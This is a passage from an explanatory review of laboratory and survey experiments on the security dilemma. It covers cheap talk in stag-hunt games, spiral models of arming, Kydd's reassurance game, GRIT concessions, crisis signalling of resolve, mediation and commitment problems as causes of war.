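Robert Aumann, a game theorist, had argued in 1990 that such promises should often be worthless. In his example, each player gets 9 if both hold back and 7 if both arm. If only one arms, that player gets 8 and the other gets 0. A player who plans to arm still does better if the other holds back, getting 8 instead of 7, so she will promise restraint whatever she intends. Since everyone would make this promise, the other player learns nothing about the sender from it. The same is true of the game with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0,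 and of most arms races, because an armed state usually prefers an unarmed rival.

In the game that Cooper and colleagues used, the safe option pays 800 whatever the other player does, so a player who means to take it gains nothing by deceiving anyone. Clark, Kay and Sefton compared this game with one in which lying pays, in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (1997; journal version 2001). The second game paid 1,000 for mutual restraint, 900 for arming against a peaceful player and 700 for mutual arming, so a player who planned to arm stood to gain 200 by persuading the other to stay peaceful.

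| Pairs in which both held back | Trust needed | No messages | One player sends | Both send |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | 80% | 0% | 53% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues, same payoffs | 80% | 2% | – | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, lying pays | 87.5% | – | – | 19% |
| Charness, three games in which lying pays | 67–87.5% | 13–21% | 84–88% | – |

In the game where players could gain by lying, they promised restraint 81 percent of the time and practiced it 42 percent of the time. Even when both had promised, only half of the choices that followed were peaceful, compared with 96 percent in the other game. Messages still did some good, since players without them held back only 19 percent of the time. The comparison between the games is imperfect because the one that rewarded lying also required more trust, so players may have armed out of caution rather than because they suspected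 a lie.

Charness got a very different result in Barcelona. One player in each pair sent the other a slip of paper marked with the option she intended to take, and then both chose. Ninety-five percent of senders said they would hold back, and in nine out of ten of these cases both players did. This held even in the game that required 87.5 percent trust, the same level as in Clark and colleagues' second game.

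Charness used a prisoner's dilemma to test whether people just felt bound by a written promise, and found that most senders lied when it paid them to. 79 percent of senders promised to cooperate, but only 12 percent of those who promised did so. Receivers expected this, and only 10 percent of them cooperated after such a promise.

In another version, senders had to write down their choice before they wrote the message. Behavior then came closer to Aumann's prediction, as the economist Joseph Farrell had suggested it would. A sender who hasn't yet chosen can reason that her best move is to keep her promise if the other player believes it, but one who has already chosen to arm can only use the promise to deceive.

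It isn't clear why promises worked so much better in Barcelona than in Clark and colleagues' experiment. Clark and colleagues reminded their players that they didn't have to do what they had announced, which may have suggested the idea of lying. Their players also never met the same opponent twice, while Charness re-paired people within groups of six, so they could meet again. But he also re-paired people this way in the sessions without messages, where few pairs cooperated, so repeated meetings can't be the whole explanation.

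It is also unclear whether two messages work better than one. In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling argue that messages work by reassuring people who doubt that others will think sensibly. A player who expects the other to choose at random will arm, and if only she can send a message, she will honestly say so. If the other player can also send one, she will listen and hold back when she hears a promise of restraint. This account fits Cooper and colleagues' results but not a 2005 experiment by Burton, Loomes and Sefton, which Ellingsen and Östling also report. In that experiment, 52 percent of pairs held back with one message and only 34 percent with two.

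### How a few aggressors could make everyone arm

In all of these games, players knew each other's payoffs. Governments usually don't, and in 2004 the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström used a model to show how much damage this uncertainty can do. *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict* (Khan, 2017) explains and tests their model.

Each country has its own cost of arming, which may be moral or political as well as financial, and only its government knows that cost. A country with a very low cost arms whatever its rival does. The others would prefer that nobody armed, but would arm if they were sure their rival would.

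This example uses invented numbers to show how the fear spreads. Suppose a country's cost of arming is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10. A country loses 11 if it is unarmed against an armed rival, and gains 0.5, before the cost of arming, if it is the only one armed. If *q* is the chance that the rival arms, a country does better to arm when its cost is below 0.5 + 10.5*q*.

Countries with costs below 0.5 arm no matter what, and they make up 5 percent of the total. Every other country therefore faces at least a 5 percent chance of an armed rival. That makes arming worthwhile for any country with a cost below about 1.03, so 10 percent now arm. A 10 percent chance of an armed rival makes arming worthwhile at costs up to about 1.58, which raises the armed share to 16 percent. The next two steps raise it to 22 and then 28 percent. After fourteen steps every country is armed, although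 95 percent would have been content to live unarmed beside an unarmed neighbor.

The spread doesn't always go this far. Baliga and Sjöström's "multiplier condition" requires that, for every possible cost, the share of countries with lower costs multiplied by the harm of being caught unarmed be at least that cost. If costs in the example ran from 0 to 20 instead, the condition would fail, and the process would stop with about 5 percent armed.

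Schelling needed nervous players or faulty warning systems to produce a gradual spiral. Baliga and Sjöström produce one with calm players who differ in how reluctant they are to arm. No player can see how reluctant the others are, so the possibility that the least reluctant will arm leads the next least reluctant to arm too.

Talk can interrupt this. In the peaceful solution that Baliga and Sjöström describe, each country first sends either a friendly or a hostile message. The most trusting countries send friendly messages, and so do the real aggressors, who want their rivals unarmed. The countries in between, which a slight fear would push into arming, send hostile ones. They care most about knowing what their rival will do, and sending a hostile message makes that predictable. Both countries arm if only one has sent a hostile message, but neither arms if both have, because each has shown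 that it isn't an aggressor.

After two friendly messages, the only danger is that the other country is a real aggressor. Trusting countries will accept the risk as long as aggressors are rare, and the countries most likely to panic have already identified themselves through their messages. The messages are informative despite Aumann's argument, because countries differ in how much they value a disarmed rival compared with a predictable one.

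### Khan's test

Khan tested the model on 160 people at the University of Birmingham, who each played once against an anonymous partner. Ten percent were type A, for whom arming always paid more. Forty percent were type B, who should arm unless they were about 98 percent sure that their partner would not. Half were type C, who were more trusting. Everyone knew these proportions but not their partner's type. In half of the sessions, Khan lowered type C's cost of arming so that the multiplier condition would hold. Khan also varied communication, letting partners exchange free-form messages before choosing in half of the sessions.

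| Players who armed, out of 40 | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier condition doesn't hold | 22 | 3 |
| Multiplier condition holds | 26 | 3 |

The multiplier made no statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.36). This may be because type C players had almost no incentive to arm. When the condition held, a type C player who expected every A and B to arm faced an armed partner exactly half the time, and at those odds arming and holding back paid the same on average. This explanation is more likely than Khan's suggestion that players couldn't follow the long chain of reasoning about what others believe, since with only three types the chain has just two steps. Khan also points out that universal arming was a possible solution in the other sessions too. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether such spirals happen.

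Talking had a much clearer effect, and in one respect a stronger one than the theory predicts. By the stated proportions, each group of 40 had four type A players, but only three people armed in each group that could talk. At least one type A player in each of these groups must therefore have held back, giving up £1 if the partner did the same. Baliga and Sjöström's theory predicts that aggressors will make a friendly promise and then arm, but some of Khan's type A players apparently made the promise and kept it.

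Khan ran two further experiments to test whether an outsider could undo this goodwill. In both, a third party recommended an option to the players. More players chose the aggressive option in some of these treatments, but none of the differences were statistically significant.

### From Option X to an arms race

Together, these games partly support the security dilemma. Players often failed to hold back even though all of them would have earned more by doing so, and this could happen without greed or a misreading of the payoffs. But the failure was less consistent than one would expect from the payoffs, since many groups held back even when arming was risk-dominant.

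Players in Khan's experiment chose between "Option X" and "Option Y" without being told that they were arming, and Dal Bó and colleagues' players chose between "1" and "2". Neutral labels keep people's opinions about war out of the results, but they also remove most of what the spiral model is about, which is how people interpret weapons. A new missile base may look like an insult or a preparation for attack, while the label "Option X" suggests neither. In the games that people played only once, they also saw their partner's choice too late to react to it.

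The effect of adding real-world context to the game is hard to predict. Missile labels had no effect on disarmament in Pilisuk's study, but national flags changed how some players behaved in Jing and colleagues' study. The opponent's identity may matter more than the names of the choices, and the stag-hunt players knew almost nothing about their opponents.

Talk also succeeded in Khan's experiment partly because the players had been told that nine out of ten partners preferred mutual restraint. In the trucking game, where the players disagreed about who should go first, talking helped much less. Baliga and Sjöström accept that talk can't help if the danger comes from false alarms, or if striking first brings such a large advantage that the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Most senders in Charness's prisoner's dilemma promised to cooperate, using the same words as most senders in his stag hunts.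 A government that receives a peaceful message may not know which of these games the sender is playing, so it may want a costly signal as well.

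## Costly signals of peaceful intent

A peaceful government whose promises aren't believed can instead make a sacrifice that an aggressor would find too great, such as cutting its army or passing up an easy conquest. These steps are also risky for a peaceful country, because the other side may take advantage of them. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out when the risk is worth taking and discussed Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts at reassurance at the end of the Cold War.

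### Kydd's model

Each of two players is either a security seeker, who most prefers mutual cooperation, or an expansionist, who most prefers to exploit a player who cooperates. Each player knows her own type but only the probability that the other is a security seeker, which Kydd calls "trust".

The game has two rounds. In each, both players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and they see the result of the first round before they play the second. These are the second-round payoffs from a laboratory version of the game:

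| What happens | Security seeker gets | Expansionist gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| She defects, the other cooperates | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Both defect | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| She cooperates, the other defects | $0 | $0 |

First-round payoffs are the same amounts multiplied by a number that sets the stakes. Both types lose the same amount when exploited, but only the expansionist gives up a profit by cooperating with a cooperator. Security seekers are therefore more willing to risk cooperating, as Kydd's result requires.

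Suppose trust is one third, the two rounds have equal stakes, and players treat first-round cooperation as proof of peaceful intentions. A security seeker who cooperates in the first round has a one-in-three chance of earning $1, so she can expect 33 cents. By the second round she knows which type she is facing and can expect another 56 cents, for a total of 89. If she defects in the first round, she can expect 44 cents, but the other player will then take her for an expansionist and defect. That leaves her 33 cents in the second round, for a total of about 78. An expansionist can expect 89 cents from defecting at the start and 78 from pretending to be peaceful. Each type does better by acting on its real intentions, so the first move reveals each player's type.

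Changing the first-round stakes can spoil this:

| First-round stakes, compared with the second | Security seeker's gain from cooperating first | Expansionist's gain from cooperating first |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | +20¢ | +16¢ |
| Equal | +11¢ | −11¢ |
| Three times | −11¢ | −78¢ |

An expansionist will cooperate once when little is at stake in order to betray the other player later, so cooperation at low stakes doesn't prove peaceful intent. But even a security seeker won't risk cooperating when a lot is at stake.

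More generally, suppose the level of trust, *t*, is below one half. With these payoffs, the expansionist stays honest if the first-round stakes are more than 2*t* times the second-round stakes, and the security seeker takes the risk if that multiple is less than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). The second limit is always higher than the first, so a first step of some size will work however little the players trust each other.

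But the range narrows quickly as trust falls. At one-third trust, the first round can be worth from 0.67 to 2 times as much as the second. At 10 percent trust, it has to be worth between 0.2 and 0.25 times as much as the second. A government that can't measure its rival's suspicions that precisely could easily miss the range, even though one always exists in the model.

### Must states assume the worst?

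Kydd's model supports signaling theorists in their long dispute with offensive realists over whether states can reassure each other. Signaling theorists hold that some gestures are safe enough for a peaceful state to make but too risky for an aggressive one to fake. Offensive realists, such as John Mearsheimer, hold that states can hardly ever be confident of each other's intentions and so have to act as if the worst were true. They say that reassurance faces a "Goldilocks problem", in which nearly every gesture is either too risky for a peaceful state or safe enough for an aggressive one to fake.

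That answers offensive realism as a theory of how calculating states should behave. People might still assume the worst when they shouldn't, and an experiment can test whether they do. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020; journal version 2021), Yoder and Haynes had 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all undergraduates, play Kydd's game.

Each of the 18 sessions had 24 to 43 games. For every game, the software paired the players at random and gave each a type. Each player had a one third, one half or two thirds chance of being a security seeker, and both players knew that chance. The first round was worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2 times as much as the second. Between rounds, each player guessed the other's type, earning 50 cents for a correct guess, and said how confident she was.

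Yoder and Haynes deliberately chose conditions that favored the model. It predicted that security seekers would cooperate in the first round in 17 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, and that pairs of them would always cooperate in the second round in 14. The main experiment included the higher levels of trust because earlier trials with only the lowest level had produced far less cooperation than predicted.

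### Right direction, wrong level

The players responded to the stakes much as Kydd's model predicts. Security seekers cooperated in the first round at about the same rate when that round was worth 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 times as much as the second, and less often when it was worth more. Expansionists' cooperation fell sharply when the stakes rose from 0.2 to 0.4. As a result, security seekers made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest. Players' trust rose more after a cooperative move when more had been at stake. Pairs of security seekers were most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

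These pairs did not cooperate very often. With all levels of trust combined, second-round cooperation peaked at just over 40 percent, at stakes of 0.6. The best result at high trust was 54 percent, where the model predicts 100. At low trust, between 60 and 80 percent of pairs failed even at intermediate stakes. Kydd had argued that peaceful states can reassure each other however mistrustful they are at first, but in the laboratory initial trust mattered a good deal. This counts less against the model itself, because at one-third trust only two of the six stakes tested, 0.8 and 1, fell inside the range that should separate the types.

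Some of the predictions are also fragile, which may explain part of the shortfall. In the second round, a security seeker gains by cooperating only if the other player is more than 50% likely to cooperate. When half of all players are security seekers and the first round has revealed nothing, she breaks even only if every security seeker cooperates, so a few nervous ones are enough to make defection sensible for the rest. The model also has a solution in which everybody defects in both rounds, which Yoder and Haynes set aside as unrealistic.

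They did, however, recalculate when cooperation would have earned more than defection, given how people actually played. At high trust and stakes of 0.6, for example, cooperating first earned an average of 91 cents, compared with 65 cents for defecting first. Across the conditions where cooperation would have earned more, security seekers still defected 43.4 percent of the time in the first round.

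The defectors drew gloomier conclusions than the cooperators from the same evidence. When the other player cooperated, the defectors' trust rose by 19 percentage points and the cooperators' by 25. The defectors guessed the other player's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the cooperators. Some defectors may also have disliked risk, but that doesn't explain why they guessed worse. Yoder and Haynes conclude that some people habitually assume the worst and that anarchy doesn't force everyone to do so, which seems the best reading of the data. These pessimists still make cooperation harder for others, because a peaceful player has to allow for meeting one.

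### What makes reassurance harder outside the laboratory

A player in this game can lose only to the person she is paired with, and everyone knows the exact stakes. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that real governments face obstacles that models of reassurance have tended to omit, and that these obstacles make peaceful intentions harder to signal than toughness.

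One reason cooperation may not reveal peaceful intent is that power shifts. A rising state has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later. In the early 2000s, China had done little to challenge the international order, but American observers knew that a hostile China would have behaved the same way while its economy grew.

Peaceful gestures also often have serious drawbacks for a sincere sender. A country that cuts its army to reassure one neighbor is also weaker against all the others. Yoder adds that observers often can't tell which issue a gesture is about. A state may give way on something it cares little about and keep its ambitions on the issue that matters to its rival.

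Leaders might avoid the cost by making a public promise that they would be embarrassed to break. In a 2017 experiment summarized on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, Kai Quek found that leaders do lose support if they enter a conflict after promising not to fight. Yoder, reviewing several such experiments, reports that the penalty for breaking an assurance is absent or smaller than the penalty for backing down from a threat. A hawkish public may not mind when its leader abandons a concession to a rival.

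Publicity can also prolong conflicts, according to a mathematical model in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025). In the model, costly private reassurances make conflict less likely to start but don't affect how long it lasts. When there is a small chance that the messages will leak, failed attempts at reconciliation go on the public record, and the conflicts that do start last longer. This result is theoretical and doesn't depend on anyone being irrational.

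### Announcing concessions in advance

In 1962, long before Kydd's model, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a practical method of reassurance called Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. As Macmillan's psychology textbook describes it, one side announces that it wants to reduce tension and then makes a small concession, while keeping its ability to retaliate. If the other side responds in kind, the concessions get larger, according to the Basel Peace Office's *Escalation or reconciliation for Ukraine* (2022). As in Kydd's model, the first step is small enough to risk, but Osgood's initiator doesn't wait for the other side to move and says beforehand what each step will be.

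Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, tested parts of this in repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a programmed opponent. In Lindskold and Collins (1978), *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, 32 groups and 32 individuals each played 30 rounds against one of four strategies. Under the GRIT strategy, the opponent stated its general intention, announced its choices truthfully and retaliated somewhat if exploited. Under the second, it used announcements to deceive. It made no announcements under the third, tit-for-tat, and copied the other side's last move. Under the fourth, it cooperated half the time.

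GRIT produced the most cooperation from both groups and individuals. The comparison with the deceitful strategy suggests that announcements have to be true to increase cooperation much, and the comparison with tit-for-tat suggests that reciprocity works better when someone explains it. In the last ten rounds, all four strategies switched to steady, unannounced cooperation, and by the end the difference in how much people cooperated had disappeared. Either the benefit of GRIT faded once the announcements stopped, or steady cooperation was enough to get cooperation from the people who had faced the other strategies.

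The wording of an offer matters too. In *Styles of Announcing Conciliation*, Lindskold and Finch (1981) gave 48 people an opponent that cooperated half the time in the first ten of 30 rounds and every time in the last ten. After round 10, some received a handwritten note that said, in effect, "If you cooperate, I will." Others received a note saying the writer would cooperate because that was how both could get the most points. The rest got no note. Both notes increased cooperation, but the unconditional one increased it more, especially in the last ten rounds, when the opponent was easiest to exploit.

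This result is encouraging for Osgood, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma can gain by cheating someone who has promised unconditionally to cooperate. But the unconditional note, unlike the conditional one, also gave a reason and pointed out that the players had a common interest. People might have responded just as well to a conditional offer that did the same.

These experiments are also only a partial test of GRIT. They seem to have had no graduated steps, since cooperative moves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma are normally all the same size. Fear also had no effect on the programmed opponent's moves, or on those of the confederate in Pilisuk's disarmament games.

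### Seeing one's own side as a threat

Players in Kydd's game know that the other player may fear them. Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when people don't realize that the other side may fear theirs. Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek looked for this bias in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), using parallel survey experiments in China and the United States.

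They found evidence of security-dilemma thinking in both countries, and more of it among the Chinese respondents. They also tested the usual remedy of asking people to consider the other side's point of view. This changed people's policy preferences, but often toward escalation. According to the University of Hong Kong abstract, perspective-taking can backfire when people feel that their identity or goals are under threat. That would make sense if people who try to imagine what a rival wants conclude that the rival wants to harm them.

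Other studies found benefits from perspective-taking. *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes* reports that, among 6,292 respondents, prompts to consider another country's perspective modestly increased support for international cooperation, though only among people with weak party loyalties. The issues were climate change and nuclear nonproliferation, on which countries have fairly obvious common interests. *Patriotism or Pressure?*, a preprint, found that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation even in the South China Sea territorial dispute. So whether perspective-taking helps doesn't depend only on the topic, and it is too early to say that empathy generally makes rivalries worse.

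Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tested four other remedies on Chinese and American respondents in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to think about the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, about trade ties, about nuclear weapons, or about the fact that each side frightens the other. None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. But a survey prompt is a weak treatment. Reading about trade ties does not give respondents something to lose, and in the experiment by Abbink and colleagues, actual trade was associated with far fewer strikes.

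Surveys can study how people judge their own country. A game between anonymous students can't, because players don't feel patriotic about an assigned role such as security seeker. Surveys can also ask about real rivals, about whom respondents already have beliefs. But respondents lose nothing by recommending escalation, and the other country never responds to their answers. Researchers also can't tell whether a respondent who fears China or the United States is mistaken. In Yoder and Haynes's game, the software assigned every player's type, so they could tell that defectors were too pessimistic.

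Surveys and student games usually don't include the people who make foreign policy. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of results from experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that political scientists tend to exaggerate how differently the two groups decide. That is some reason to take both methods seriously, although none of the elites in those experiments was deciding whether to disarm.

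## Bargaining in a crisis when resolve is hidden

A government that wants to reassure a rival has to show that it isn't aggressive, but in a crisis it may need to show that it would rather fight than give way. A government that is bluffing will claim the same thing. Political scientists study this problem with a short game in which one player challenges another, who has to guess whether the challenger is serious.

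### Challenge, resist, fight

In *Belief Updating in Sequential Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, Tingley and Wang (2010) ran a version with at most three moves. The challenger first decides whether to challenge the target. If she does, the target either concedes or resists. If he resists, she has to fight or back down.

| How it ends | Challenger gets | Target gets |
|---|---|---|
| No challenge | 0 | 0 |
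| Target concedes | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Target resists, challenger backs down | −0.1 or −0.3 | 0.5 |
| They fight | 0.5 + her private value | 0.5 + his private value |

The private value is the player's type. A computer draws it separately for each player from a bell-shaped distribution centered on zero, with half of the draws falling between −1.1 and 1.1. Each player sees only their own value. A player with a higher value gains more from a fight, so the value represents resolve.

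The game is easiest to solve backwards from the last move. A challenger who meets resistance should fight whenever her value is above −0.8 if she loses 0.3 by backing down, or above −0.6 if she loses 0.1.

A challenger with a lower value can still bluff. She gains 0.5 if the target concedes and pays the cost of backing down if he resists. If that cost is 0.1, bluffing is profitable on average as long as the target is less than 83 percent likely to resist. If it is 0.3, the limit is 62.5 percent.

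Whether targets resist depends in turn on how many challengers they expect to be bluffing. If backing down is cheap, they can expect about a third of challengers to retreat, so about 78 percent of targets should resist. That is still below the 83 percent above which bluffing loses money, so everyone should challenge, however weak. If backing down is expensive, about 69 percent of targets should resist even though they expect every challenger to fight. Bluffing now loses money if more than 62.5 percent resist, so only the most resolute two thirds should challenge.

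The target therefore learns a good deal from a challenge when the penalty for backing down is large, but nothing when it is small. In research on real crises, this penalty often represents the support a leader loses at home by making a threat and then abandoning it.

The higher penalty for retreating removes bluffs but prevents few fights. By the same arithmetic, about 50 percent of pairs should fight when the penalty is low and 46 percent when it is high. Fighting is also oddly attractive in this game, since it pays the average player 0.5, as much as a challenger gets when the target concedes. The game is therefore a poor guide to how often wasteful wars break out, but it is better suited to studying what players learn from each other's moves.

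### What players learned from each move

Tingley and Wang had 96 undergraduates play many rounds, each with a new partner. The cost of backing down stayed the same throughout a session. After seeing what the other player did, each player guessed the other's private value.

Players might guess carelessly if accuracy earned them nothing, and a badly designed payment could tempt them to misreport what they believed. Tingley and Wang used a quadratic scoring rule, which paid 0.5 points minus 0.1 times the square of the error. Suppose a player thinks her opponent's value is equally likely to be 0 or 2. If she guesses 1, she is off by 1 either way and loses 0.1. If she guesses 2, she loses nothing half the time and 0.4 the other half, for an average loss of 0.2. In general, part of her expected penalty comes from uncertainty she can't change, and the rest grows with the distance between her guess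 and the average value she expects, so she earns the most on average by reporting that value.

| What the opponent did | Average guess, cheap retreat | True average, cheap retreat | Average guess, expensive retreat | True average, expensive retreat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Didn't challenge | −1.16 | −1.80 | −1.44 | −1.87 |
| Resisted | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
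| Conceded | −1.19 | −1.93 | −1.36 | −1.88 |

The players' guesses all moved in the right direction. Players took a challenge as a sign of strength and a concession as a sign of weakness. They also read more into a challenge when retreat carried a large penalty, as the theory predicts. But in the other three situations, their guesses moved only 62 to 77 percent of the way from zero to the true average, a pattern psychologists call conservative updating.

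Players differed in ways the averages don't show. After a concession, about a third of the guesses were exactly zero, as if the player had learned nothing. Without those guesses, the averages would be about −1.8 when the penalty for retreating was low and −2.0 when it was high, both close to the truth. At least after concessions, the shortfall seems to come mostly from players who didn't change their guesses at all.

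Underreacting also did not reduce players' payoffs in the game. The game ends once someone declines to challenge or concedes, and a challenger who meets resistance should decide whether to fight based only on her own value. Only the target's guess after a challenge could affect a decision, and players did not underreact in that case. More than 90 percent of targets' decisions had the highest expected payoff given their stated beliefs. People may pay closer attention when a belief affects their decision, so the experiment is only modest evidence that a government would misjudge a rival in a real crisis.

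Players were worse at following indirect effects. When retreat carries a large penalty, a target who resists should be more resolute, because he expects a fight. Challengers' guesses about the resolve of targets who resisted rose only from 0.55 to 0.64, a difference that could be due to chance.

Even players with perfectly accurate expectations would sometimes regret their choices in this game. A challenger who bluffs when the odds are good may still meet a resolute target. This is a miscalculation only if she misjudged the odds. She might do so when facing the same opponent again if she treated an earlier concession as uninformative.

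### Paying to be believed

The cost of backing down ties a challenger's hands because she pays it only if she retreats. She pays a sunk cost immediately and can't recover it. In theory, paying a sunk cost can signal resolve, because resolute players should be more willing to do so.

Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, tested this idea in three experiments, randomly assigning the senders' resolve. As the theory predicts, resolute senders were more likely to sink costs, so the payments contained information about resolve. But contrary to the theory, receivers did not give way as the senders had expected. A sender could therefore pay for a signal and still face the confrontation she was trying to avoid. This is a clearer case of miscalculation than a failed bluff, because senders were wrong about how receivers would react.

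Quek's result doesn't settle whether people understand such signals. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) gave a survey experiment to members of the Israeli parliament and to ordinary citizens, and both groups judged a leader to be more resolved after either kind of costly signal. The results may differ because the survey asked what people thought of a leader, while Quek's receivers had to decide whether to give something up, which they could refuse to do even if they believed the sender was determined.

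Quek's later paper *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* reports that recent evidence on whether costly signals work is mixed, and that policymakers rarely mention the logic of sinking costs when they send such signals. If few leaders think in these terms, it is less surprising that receivers in a laboratory don't either.

### Confiding in a mediator

A player who admits weakness to an opponent invites a larger demand. She might be more honest with a mediator who keeps the admission secret. The game theorist Roger Myerson showed that such a mediator can reduce conflict even with no money to offer, no information of his own and no power to enforce anything. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested a version of his idea at Columbia University.

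Two players had to divide 100 units. Each was either strong or weak, and knew only her own strength and the chance that her opponent was strong, which was one half in some sessions and one third in others. If they failed to agree, only 70 units were left. Two players of the same strength then got 35 each, while a strong player who faced a weak one took all 70.

In one treatment, the players sent each other messages about their strength and then made demands. In another, they sent the messages privately to a computer, which either recommended a division or refused to mediate. A refusal meant conflict, as did a rejection by either player. Everyone knew the computer's rules. These were the rules when half of the players were strong:

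| Messages to the computer | What the computer did |
|---|---|
| Both claimed to be weak | Recommended 50–50 |
| One claimed to be strong, one weak | Recommended 70–30 five times in eight, otherwise 50–50 |
| Both claimed to be strong | Recommended 50–50 half the time, otherwise refused |

The refusals discourage weak players from claiming to be strong. The occasional equal split between a strong and a weak player prevents a strong player who is offered 50 from knowing whether her opponent is weak. If she knew he was, she would reject the offer and fight for 70. If everyone is honest, her opponent is strong with probability 4/7 and weak with probability 3/7. Fighting would bring her 35 against a strong opponent and 70 against a weak one, which averages exactly 50, so she has no reason to reject the offer. If everyone is honest and accepts, seven out of eight disputes end peacefully. The rest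 end in conflict by design, because without the refusals weak players would have no reason to tell the truth.

But a small deviation can upset this arrangement. If one weak player in ten claims to be strong, the value of fighting to a strong player rises from 50 units to about 50.3, and a strong player who simply compared payoffs would reject every equal split. If all strong players did this, peaceful settlements would fall from 87.5 percent to about 53 percent, mostly because strong players were responding to a gain of less than a third of a unit.

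Casella and colleagues also had participants take turns as mediator, without a fixed program. These were the results from 144 participants:

| | Weak players who admitted it | Peaceful outcomes | Best outcome in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half strong: direct messages | 31% | 57% | – |
| Half strong: computer mediator | 57% | 55% | 87.5% |
| Half strong: human mediator | 38% | 50% | – |
| One third strong: direct messages | 30% | 49% | – |
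| One third strong: computer mediator | 64% | 46% | 78% |
| One third strong: human mediator | 49% | 40% | – |

The computer made weak players much more honest but did not make peace more common. When half of the players were strong, lies by weak players led the computer to refuse more often. Strong players who had told the truth also rejected more than a third of the equal splits they were offered, though the theory predicts that calculating players would reject even more once some people lie.

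Few of these departures cost the players much. More than nine in ten strong players, and 64 percent of weak ones, lost less than 5 percent of the most they could have earned given how others behaved. The departures were small only in terms of lost earnings, since about four in ten weak players failed to admit their weakness. A player who loses only a few cents from a wrong choice has little reason to correct it, even if it makes conflict more likely for the pair.

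When a third of the players were strong, peace was still far less common than predicted, even though the computer never offered an honest strong player 50. The delicate balance around the 50–50 offer therefore can't be the whole explanation. Some strong players claimed to be weak and then rejected whatever the computer recommended. They lost nothing on average by doing this, because a strong player who faced a weak one could get 70 from either an agreement or a fight.

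Human mediators were reluctant to decline. They earned 60 points if the players accepted their recommendation, 20 if a player rejected it and 40 if they declined to mediate. When half of the players were strong and both sides claimed strength, human mediators declined 36 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the computer. Declining less often weakens the players' incentive to be honest about their strength.

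A mediator designed for a theoretical peace rate of 80 percent instead of 87.5 might do better. The computer would always recommend 70–30 to a strong and a weak player, and would offer 50–50 to one in five pairs in which both players claimed to be strong. Strong players would then know whom they faced, and a few lies would no longer give them a reason to reject an equal split. Casella and colleagues suggest testing programs that give players a clear reason to comply. They also describe an experiment by Blume, Lai and Lim in which mediation did increase honesty and moderately improved earnings, though only one side had private information.

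### Fighting with nothing hidden

Hidden strength is one of two main explanations that James Fearon gave in 1995 for war between calculating states. War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there should usually be some division that both prefer to fighting. They may fail to find that division because each has private information that it has a motive to misrepresent. Even when both sides are fully informed, they may be unable to commit to such a division because one side will later have both the power and an incentive to break the agreement.

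Quek (2013), in *Rationalist Causes of War*, tested both explanations with a game in which two countries bargain over 10 points. If they fight, each loses 2 points. In the first stage the countries are equally strong, and a war leaves each with 3 points. In the second stage country A is stronger, and a war leaves A with 5 points and B with 1.

A makes an offer in the first stage. If B accepts, the game moves to the second stage, where A can replace the offer with a lower one. Suppose A offers 4 points and keeps 6. Both would be better off with that deal than with a war. But in the second stage B will settle for as little as 1 point, so A has an incentive to cut the offer. B can foresee this and does better to fight at once for 3 points.

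Quek varied whether agreements were enforceable and whether the players had private information. War was much more likely when agreements were not enforceable. Private information had no significant effect, though it might in other crises, depending on what is hidden and how much a player gains by lying about it. The results also show that full information isn't enough to prevent war. In a later experiment in the same series, players knew all the payoffs but could not make enforceable agreements, and 75 percent of pairs ended up at war.

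That experiment also tested whether a hostile third country could prevent war. In one treatment, country C could attack after any war between A and B and take whatever they had left. Every player in C's position did so. With C in the game, the war rate fell to 22 percent.

C reduced war by making fighting worthless to B, who could no longer secure 3 points by striking early. It did not make A's promises any more trustworthy. The result is closer to that of Smith and colleagues, whose players fought less when fighting destroyed more. The difference between reducing war and making promises trustworthy is clearest in the later rounds, when C could attack only B. Players who had already been playing with C fought about as often as before, but A's average final offer fell from 3.2 points to 2.0, as A had found that it could exploit B without starting a war.

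After five rounds without C, players faced it in the sixth. Wars in the first stage fell from 80 percent to zero, as one would expect if B had been fighting early to avoid exploitation. But 42 percent of pairs still fought in the second stage, when B got nothing from a war and lost whatever A had offered. Neither of Fearon's explanations accounts for those wars. The most likely reason is anger at a poor offer, or a failure to realize that C would attack.

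Another treatment let A give up its future advantage by reducing its arms in the first stage, which would keep the two sides equally strong in the second. A calculating player in that role should do this, because B will then accept an offer of 3, leaving A with 7. Otherwise B will fight, leaving A with 3. Only about half of the A players reduced their arms. War was less common when they did, though Quek could not randomly assign that choice. Players who kept their weapons may have hoped to collect 9 points later from an opponent who did not anticipate this. If so, A's own miscalculation kept a real commitment problem from being solved.

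### When a long future makes war more likely

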